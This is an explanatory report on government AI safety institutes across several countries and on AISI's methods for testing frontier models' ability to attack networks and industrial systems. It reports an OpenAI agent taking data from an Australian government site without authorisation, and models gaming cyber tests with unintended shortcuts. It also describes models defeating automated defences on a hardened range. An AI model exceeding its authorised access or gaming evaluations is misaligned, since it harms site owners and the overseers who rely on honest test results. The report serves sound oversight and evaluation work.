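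The American experience weakens the claim that compulsion ends cooperation, because Anthropic offered the government more help after the June controls than before. On the day the controls ended, the company promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this extended nearly two years of joint work, and the company had a strong reason to please an administration that had just shut down its best products.

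The June order is a poor model for a British law, though. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to work out what to fix. Organisations that were using the models to find flaws in their own systems also lost access to them. If Parliament gave AISI or a regulator the power to stop a release, the law would need to require published grounds, evidence that the company could answer, and a quick appeal. Otherwise a mistaken order could take a defensive tool away from hospitals and water companies when they needed it.

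### What a British law could reach

Parliament's best leverage over AI companies is its control of access to the British market. It could forbid them to offer a frontier model in the UK until AISI had tested it for a minimum period, and require them to explain what they had done about the findings. A company that wanted British customers would probably comply. This would deal with the problem that MPs found in 2024, when some developers did not provide their models.

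A British rule would not have secured Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model in Britain. It also could not override an American export control. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the June directive an escalation in the use of these controls. A company under conflicting orders from both governments would almost certainly obey Washington, because it has far more to lose there. A strict British rule might also persuade some developers not to launch in the UK. British operators would then go without the model, while an attacker overseas could still use it against them.

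Britain could ask for the American test results instead, but it would depend on the US sharing them privately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the US government was keeping its process for reviewing new models confidential. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relayed reports that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

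Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, has proposed that Britain train its own model. He put the cost at millions of pounds, not billions. AISI would have dependable access to such a model, and public services could use it if American suppliers withdrew. But AISI would learn little from testing it about what an attacker could do with Mythos.

AISI can do some work without anyone's permission. How much depends on how the developer releases the model:

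| Type of model | What AISI can do without special permission | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, so anyone can download it | Run it on its own computers, try to strip out the safeguards and test for as long as it likes | A chance to test before attackers have the model |
| On general sale | Test it as a customer, within the developer's terms | Less restricted versions and inside information about the safeguards |
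| Available only to chosen partners, like Mythos 5.1 | Test a related public version, if one exists | The restricted version itself |
| Unreleased | Study earlier models and estimate the likely improvement | The model |

Open-weight models are becoming a more useful guide to what attackers can do, and AISI could learn a good deal from them even if every American company refused to cooperate. Nextgov reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of leading American models. In Anthropic's comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report.

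If AISI has to wait for a model's release to test it, an attacker can start work on the same day as AISI. Testing the model several weeks earlier gives the NCSC time to tell a water company which remote connections to close first.

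## How other governments copied and changed the design

Within five months of AISI's launch, the United States had its own institute and had agreed to test models jointly with AISI. By May 2026, according to the report in The Indian Express, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had similar bodies. Olivia Shen, who directs a technology programme at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, described AISI as a template for them. She helped organise a 2025 visit to Australia by Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, and the Australian institute opened the following year.

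Few governments copied the whole design. AISI puts scientists inside government and gives them money and computing power, but no authority over AI companies. The United States housed its scientists in a standards agency. France coordinated its existing laboratories, and the European Union (EU) added legal powers. Australia built a small laboratory and then decided it also needed a regulator.

### The American institute

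The Biden administration placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST has no power over AI companies, but it has long worked with American industry on voluntary standards, which made it suitable for an institute that depended on companies' consent. In April 2024, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart agreed to share research and access to models, and to exchange experts. Before the end of that year, they published the results of two joint pre-release tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

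On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But much of the technical work survived. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that CAISI will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

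Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American AI with that of adversaries, to look for backdoors (hidden means of access) in foreign systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last instruction makes CAISI an awkward partner for any foreign government that wants to regulate American models.

CAISI has excellent access to developers' models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI's partners since 2024, had renegotiated theirs, so every major American developer was taking part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from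 other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

CAISI is a much weaker institution. The June 2026 executive order on early access leaves the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that NIST helps build the classified benchmark behind that decision, but the NSA sets the threshold in consultation with two cyber security offices. The White House finalised its framework for these tests in August. A month later it still had not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

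CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The claim about reporting lines comes from two unnamed former officials. The halt in publication is better established, because members of Congress had been asking about it since August.

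The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". CAISSI still issues guidance, including ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break the rules during training or testing. The practices cover detecting the behaviour, shutting it down and confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes.

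### Australia's laboratory and its planned regulator

Australia's government announced its institute in late 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) said the institute would carry out technical assessments, work with other countries and publish research. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the institute would be part of the department, advise on changes to the law and make sure AI companies complied with existing law.

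Government papers released under freedom of information law show how officials planned the institute. In one plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told recruiters to prioritise technical experts so that they could begin assessing frontier models. A project board would settle the scope, budget and performance measures. A brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warned that buying computers and hiring under the ordinary public service rules would take several months. Officials expected the institute to begin testing frontier AI in-house by 30 April 2026.

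Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, later announced that the institute was "up and running", "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and already testing the most powerful models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies among its work. These signs are promising, but a company can sign a memorandum and allow testing without giving the institute its models before release.

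Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed an agreement between their two institutes in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The institutes promised to share what they learn about the capabilities of frontier models, including their possible uses in cyber attacks and defence. They will also research emerging risks and work on common testing methods. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the agreement "will also open the door to staff exchanges". These may be the most valuable part for a new institute, because a few months beside an experienced British team would teach an Australian tester things that rarely reach a published paper, such as how to tell whether a model has failed a task or the test itself is broken.

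The British announcement promised less than the 2024 agreement with the Americans, which covered access to models. It promised an exchange of insights on AI capabilities, which could mean anything from a confidential briefing before a launch to a discussion of public reports.

On 18 June, less than a month after the signing, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The information included no sensitive personal data, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. On 10 November he announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the regulator's rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to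 operate in Australia.

Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an account in Arabic, lists six duties for those companies:

- protect their models during development and use;
- identify serious risks and manage them;
- allow independent evaluations of safety and security;
- tell the government quickly about incidents;
- publish their arrangements for safety and governance;
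- keep up with the standards as these change.

Australia's planned AI safety regulator will be able to fine companies, although the government has not announced the amounts or a starting date. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that ministers were still writing the legislation. They have accepted the recommendations of a review that proposed a new criminal offence for companies that build a model and take no reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.

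Australia's institute will give the regulator technical expertise but leave enforcement to it. This separation could preserve some of the frankness that British ministers value in AISI's dealings with companies. But developers will know that the institute's findings may reach the regulator, and an engineer who would describe a weak safeguard to a scientist may want a lawyer present if that scientist advises the regulator.

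### A regulator in Brussels and coordinators elsewhere

The EU's AI Office is the clearest case of a testing body with legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and fine companies that break the rules. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The EU chose this approach because it had already decided to regulate AI and needed a body to enforce the rules. Its market is also large enough that most developers want to stay in it. But the Act does not require companies to submit each model to the AI Office for testing before launch, so European officials who want access before then still have to ask the developer.

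France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) coordinates existing state bodies instead of replacing them with a new laboratory. France already had Inria, the national research institute for digital science, which began working with AISI in February 2024. A country that already employs such researchers can start testing without competing to hire a hundred more.

India and China have also relied on existing institutions. India's design has a central hub with universities and research bodies around it, and China's counterpart is an association of research organisations. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, but a coordinator cannot easily tell scientists employed elsewhere to put their other work aside when a new model arrives. Companies may also hesitate to share a confidential model with several organisations. Their reluctance matters less in China, where the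 leading developers are Chinese and the government has other ways to influence them.

The table sets these bodies beside AISI. Where it gives no founding date, it gives the earliest dated activity.

| Body | Founding date or earliest dated activity | Host body | Published money | Legal powers | Access to unreleased models | Infrastructure in the remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the changes of July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | About £60 million a year | None | Voluntary | Yes |
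| United States | Working with AISI by April 2024; CAISI from June 2025 | NIST | $10 million a year | None | Voluntary, with all major American developers | Not named in the 2025 mandate; NIST has a separate centre for it |
| Canada | UK partnership, May 2024 | | About A$50 million over five years | | | |
| Singapore | Joined the network, November 2024 | | About A$11 million a year | | | |
| Japan | Joined the network, November 2024 | | | | | |
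| South Korea | Joined the network, November 2024 | | | | | |
| EU AI Office | Joined the network, November 2024 | European Commission | | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, through the Commission | No general right | |
| France | Inria's partnership with AISI, February 2024 | | | | | |
| India | Institute formed by May 2026 | | | | | |
| China | Institute formed by May 2026 | | | | | |
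| Australia | Announced in 2025, opened in 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.4 million over four years | Planned for a separate regulator | Memorandums with developers | |

ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, collected the Australian, Canadian and Singaporean figures. It put the UK's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million, more than fifteen times Australia's, although the two sums may cover different periods. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, so no government comes close to matching the AI companies' spending.

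NIST has a separate centre for critical infrastructure, to which it assigned part of its work on the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI (NIST, 2026). The people who test frontier models and the people who study AI in infrastructure therefore work for the same agency but have different tasks, which is one drawback of a standards agency with many other programmes.

### The international network

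On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, their institutes and offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest ways to reduce them.

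The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Australia could join a year before it announced an institute because the network also admits government offices that work on AI safety. India and China are not members. China's absence matters more, since Chinese companies build some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

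Members agreed in San Diego in December 2025 to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates its work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities. But the British and American governments had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year, and the American institute had orders to resist foreign regulation. The United States probably found it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement.

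The narrower purpose has produced some useful work. In February 2026 the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had yet to settle. NIST announced it in the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the Americans were still taking part. Full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is mainly for independent testers outside government.

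Much of the guidance concerns mistakes that cause two tests of the same model to produce different results. One team may give the model more time to reason, or accept a partly correct answer that another team would reject. The guidance covers the settings testers use to generate answers and the rules they use to score them. It also covers elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and tools until the model performs as well as it can. Poor elicitation is dangerous in a security test because a model that seems unable to carry out an attack might succeed with a better prompt.

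The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers by three members on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of the model alone. A hospital's booking assistant, for instance, consists of a model, the hospital's instructions, the patient records it can open and the checks staff make on its work, and any of these can fail. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold cyber test data and the details of successful jailbreaks. INESIA advised testers with limited time, computing power and access to identify the decision a test will inform, start with something quick and go deeper only if the first results give them a reason to.

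Agents are next on the network's list. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious error it made while booking it. Similarly, checking only that a maintenance agent closed its ticket will not show that it strayed into a control network to do so.

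### A joint test in ten languages

Members of the network have also run tests together. One, whose results came out in 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, which leaves the United States as the only member that did not.

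The testers prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi, and gave them to two open-weight models. The prompts included requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, requests for private information or copyrighted material, and attempts to get around the safeguards by trickery. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed the answers.

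The safeguards held better in some languages than in others, and the differences varied with the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, and its verdicts sometimes differed from those of the human reviewers. The judge's unreliability is the more awkward finding for institutes, because they use AI judges to save money. A small team that cannot afford human reviewers in every language might wrongly conclude that a model is safe in Telugu because the judge made a mistake.

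Two models are too few to show how far the problem extends, and both are now old. The exercise was mainly a trial of methods, and it worked as one, since no single institute could easily have found reviewers for all ten languages. Members then ran a similar exercise on agents, which AISI described in July 2025. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats, which are closer to the concerns of a bank or a water company.

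### Whether a smaller state needs its own laboratory

For a smaller state, using another country's results would be better value than running its own tests. Australia's A$29.4 million over four years comes to A$7.35 million a year. If each specialist cost A$250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 29 people and leave nothing for computing power. Those specialists would be repeating tests that AISI has a far bigger team to run, on models that AISI is more likely to have access to.

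Access to models is also a reason for other governments to rely on British testing rather than build their own laboratories, at least in normal times. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. An Australian laboratory, however good its staff, could not have tested Mythos, but officials in Canberra could read the British results.

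However, a state that relies on another country's institute can lose access to its results if the two fall out or if the institute loses its own access to models. In 2026, CAISI stopped publishing and the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, and both would have hurt such a state. Australia's agreement with the UK could not have helped with a model that the UK did not have. AISI also does not publish everything it finds, and the Canadian institute would withhold details such as cyber test data, which are among those that the defender of a power grid would most like to see.

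A state without its own testers also has little to offer in return. The British can reasonably share more with a partner that sends back findings about other models or lends them a good engineer for six months. In the language exercise, Kenya and Singapore contributed something the British lacked, and they did not need a frontier laboratory to do it.

Foreign institutes will not do some of the work Australia needs. AISI has little reason to check how an AI assistant behaves when an Australian hospital connects it to the hospital's records. After the June breach, the Australian government needed people who could judge whether OpenAI's account of the agent's behaviour was complete, which it could not have determined from foreign test scores. The planned regulator will need such people even more, because a company facing a fine will bring its own experts to dispute the evidence.

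Some Australians see a larger role for their country. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, argued that international agreements to limit AI would fail without a way to verify commitments, and that Australia could provide one. That would require much more access than Australia is known to have. To inspect American and Chinese laboratories, it would need both governments to agree, and even Britain cannot currently count on that.

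Most smaller states would therefore do better with a modest laboratory that borrows what it can. INESIA's advice about limited resources suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Repeating the British test of whether Mythos can attack a corporate network would change few of the Australian government's decisions, because the British result already gives operators reason to act. A local laboratory could instead test whether an agent can get from a particular water company's office computers to its pumps, which nobody in Britain is going to do, and the company would learn which connection to close.

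The laboratory risks becoming too small even to work out what shared results from London mean for an Australian hospital or power company. If three of its twenty testers leave for industry in the same year, the rest may have time only to answer ministers' questions and attend the network's meetings.

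## How models are tested for the ability to attack infrastructure

The AI Security Institute's judgement about whether a model could attack infrastructure depends on choices its researchers mostly make before they run the model. The institute describes these choices only in general terms, so the last column of the table applies them to an invented attack on a water company.

| Step | What AISI does | The water company |
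|---|---|---|
| Choose a scenario | Works with the NCSC and other security partners to identify attacks that could do serious harm | An outsider changes the chlorine dose |
| List the capabilities | Defines what the model would have to be able to do, and how expert its user would have to be | Finding a weakness, getting from the office computers to the controllers, understanding the dosing process |
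| Build tasks | Writes tests of increasing difficulty | An exercise for each skill, then a simulated network that requires all of them |
| Run the model | Repeats each test several times within a fixed budget | Five or ten attempts |
| Compare with people | Times experts on the same tasks or asks how long they would take | An expert might need 20 minutes for one exercise and 20 hours for the whole network |
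| Judge the risk | Relates the scores to conditions outside the laboratory | Can an outsider reach the controllers, and would the staff notice? |

A test's usefulness depends largely on which capabilities it covers. Attackers who can already break into an office network gain little from a model that can do the same. A model would help them far more if it supplied a skill they lack, which at a treatment works might be knowing how the dosing process responds when somebody changes a setting. AISI plans to study which missing capabilities hold attackers back.

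### Short tasks and expert probing

Short tasks measure one skill at a time. In a typical task, the testers hide text on a computer that has a weakness, and the model passes if it returns that text. A program can mark the answer instantly. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that speed matters because AISI often has access to an unreleased model for only a short time.

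AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need. One set of 70, which it uses to compare models over time, has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of cyber security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models by their average success rate over five attempts at each task.

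Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. The difference is within the margin of error. AISI has added tasks over the years, so the early and late scores may not come from identical tests.

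A pass or fail score doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding, so testers divide some tasks into checkpoints or have another AI model read the record of an attempt and report where the tested model got stuck. Some tasks come from public competitions, and a model may have seen their solutions in training because players post them online. AISI also commissions its own tasks, which avoids this problem and lets it choose the risks it measures.

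Human experts can examine a model more flexibly. An expert may give the model a hard task and offer hints between steps to see how few it needs. Or the expert may play an attacker with little skill, asking the model how to achieve some harmful result and pressing for detail where the answers look worrying. Neither method produces a score that AISI can plot. An expert may decide only that a capability is worrying enough to need a proper test, but that could still alert AISI early to something its existing tests don't cover.

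### What a cyber range adds

A model can pass every short task and still be unable to carry out an attack, because an attack requires using many skills in the right order and recovering from mistakes. Short tasks usually involve a few computers that can all connect to one another. Ghanem pointed out that these tasks contain few false leads and little of the dull searching that takes up much of an intruder's time. AISI built its cyber ranges to include both.

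AISI found that cyber ranges already on the market were rarely suitable. Many are built to train people, so they demonstrate one weakness and steer the player towards it. Ghanem suspected that good replicas of company networks are scarce because the people who can build them are busy defending real ones. AISI chose to simulate whole computers on its own servers, which lets it combine ordinary office machines with an imitation of an industrial controller. Testers can then check whether the model changed what the controller does, which is closer to the harm a water company fears than whether the model found a hidden piece of text.

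By May 2026, AISI had published results from two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network, with about 20 computers in four sections. A model has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models first completed it later than "The Last Ones" despite its having fewer steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

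AISI reports how many runs reached the end of a range and how many steps the model completed on average. It also plots the steps completed against the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as a rough measure of how much work the model has done. Counting steps shows where a model tends to stall but not why. AISI acknowledges that a model may stop because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

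### The time horizon

Scores on ranges and short tasks are hard to compare across years because testers have to replace tests that have become too easy. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks.

Testers first assign each short task a length, which is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The curve normally falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which it crosses a chosen success rate. METR usually reports the horizon at 50% success, whereas AISI's recent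 work uses 80%, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's collection, attempted with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

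AISI then looks at how quickly the horizon of the best models doubles. If the horizon starts at h0 and doubles every d months, its length after t months is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The table applies both figures to a starting value of 16 minutes to show how much the doubling time matters. It is not a forecast for any model.

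| Months from the start | Horizon if d = 4.7 months | Horizon if d = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 4.7 | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9.4 | 64 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 14.1 | 128 minutes | 54 minutes |

After 14.1 months, the faster rate has produced exactly three doublings and a horizon more than twice as long as the slower rate would give. Even small errors in the doubling time, d, have large effects. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of d ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would give horizons from 174 down to 113 minutes over the same period.

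Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview arrived only about seven months after Sonnet 4.5.

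That comparison makes the jump look more precisely measured than it is. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell from these tests where the newest models would begin to fail. There are also only six tasks, and AISI has timed few people on them. If those six happen to suit AI models, the estimated horizon is too long. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off.

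Human time may also not be a good measure of difficulty for a machine. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and found that human time predicted difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but with a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the middle of that range, though the kink may not appear in AISI's cyber tasks, which are different.

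### How the token limit lowers the scores

AISI's time horizons are too short because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens. On the ranges a model may use up to 100 million, and AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The newest models gain most from a higher limit. AISI also gives models only a simple scaffold (the software that lets them use tools and keep track of their work), and a determined attacker could build a better one.

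AISI keeps the limit so that old and new models can be compared. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon for them. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it makes the horizon a bad guide to what a well-funded attacker could do today. A government would learn more about the worst case from the range results, where the budget is larger.

Tests can also overstate a model's skill if testers count an attempt as a pass when the model used a shortcut that the designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. To catch it, testers have to read the records of individual runs, which takes time they may not have before a launch.

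### What the models did on the first two ranges

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 had failed to finish Cooling Tower. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, then raised the figure to 3 in its May update.

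Ten runs are too few to pin down a success rate. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248, so Mythos Preview's true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from roughly 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives 31% to 83%. The intervals for the two checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap a great deal, so luck could explain much of the apparent improvement between them. The first completion of Cooling Tower is firmer evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model can complete it.

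The interval covers only the variation in results that AISI would see if it ran the same model on the same range many more times. It leaves out the much larger uncertainty about how the model would perform on other networks, which repeated runs on one range do little to reduce.

### Newer models and the open-weight lag

By July, leading models completed The Last Ones more reliably. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on average came close to completing the range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and that the best of them completed all 32 in 7 of 10 runs.

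Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in 10 runs. This mattered because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, after which the company could not monitor every use or withdraw it. The time defenders have to prepare is therefore roughly the gap between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one.

AISI has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the cyber ranges, a lag of four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI has more confidence in the comparison on short tasks because it has few ranges.

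Open models could easily fall further behind again. GLM-5.2 caught up with models that came before the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones only three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it averaged 17 steps, compared with the 22 or so that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had averaged in the spring. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in about 20.

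Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices make a low success rate less reassuring. If a model succeeds once in ten tries and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An attacker can keep trying on a range, where failure has no consequences, but on a real network the first failed attempt might lead the defender to close the way in.

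### Why a range is not a power station

The biggest difference between the first two ranges and a working power station is that the ranges have no security staff or defensive software. A model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The ranges also start with the intruder already inside the network. At a power station, getting that far might be the hardest part of an attack, or it might take only one careless employee. The designers put weaknesses into the ranges and made sure that a complete attack route existed, whereas a real site may not have one.

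Results from Cooling Tower are also hard to generalise because it simulates only one industrial system. Power stations differ in their equipment and layout, and their staff can often shut down a process or run it by hand. They may also have mechanical safety devices that no computer can override. A model that completes seven simulated steps has shown some ability to work with industrial controls, which is worrying in a general-purpose product, but an engineer would need to know much more before concluding that it could cut off a real electricity supply.

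But some real sites are easier targets than a range. A model that never finished Cooling Tower might still break into a neglected site with an old remote connection and a default password. Each site therefore needs its own test. The US Department of Energy wants utilities and grid operators to use its tool for this, Stormbreaker. They can change one part of a test at a time, such as the model's tools or instructions, and see how much difference it makes. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

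### A range with some defences

AISI promised in April to build ranges with active defences, and on 1 December 2026 it reported results from one that partly fulfils that promise. "Zero Energy" imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its computers run software that automatically detects and blocks malicious activity. AISI did not plant any route through it. The testers told the model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no hints.

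AISI spent five months on the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quoted Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

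| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
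| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

These results are much more consistent than the earlier ones. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the models formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range. This weakens the argument that models succeed only because somebody has left them clues.

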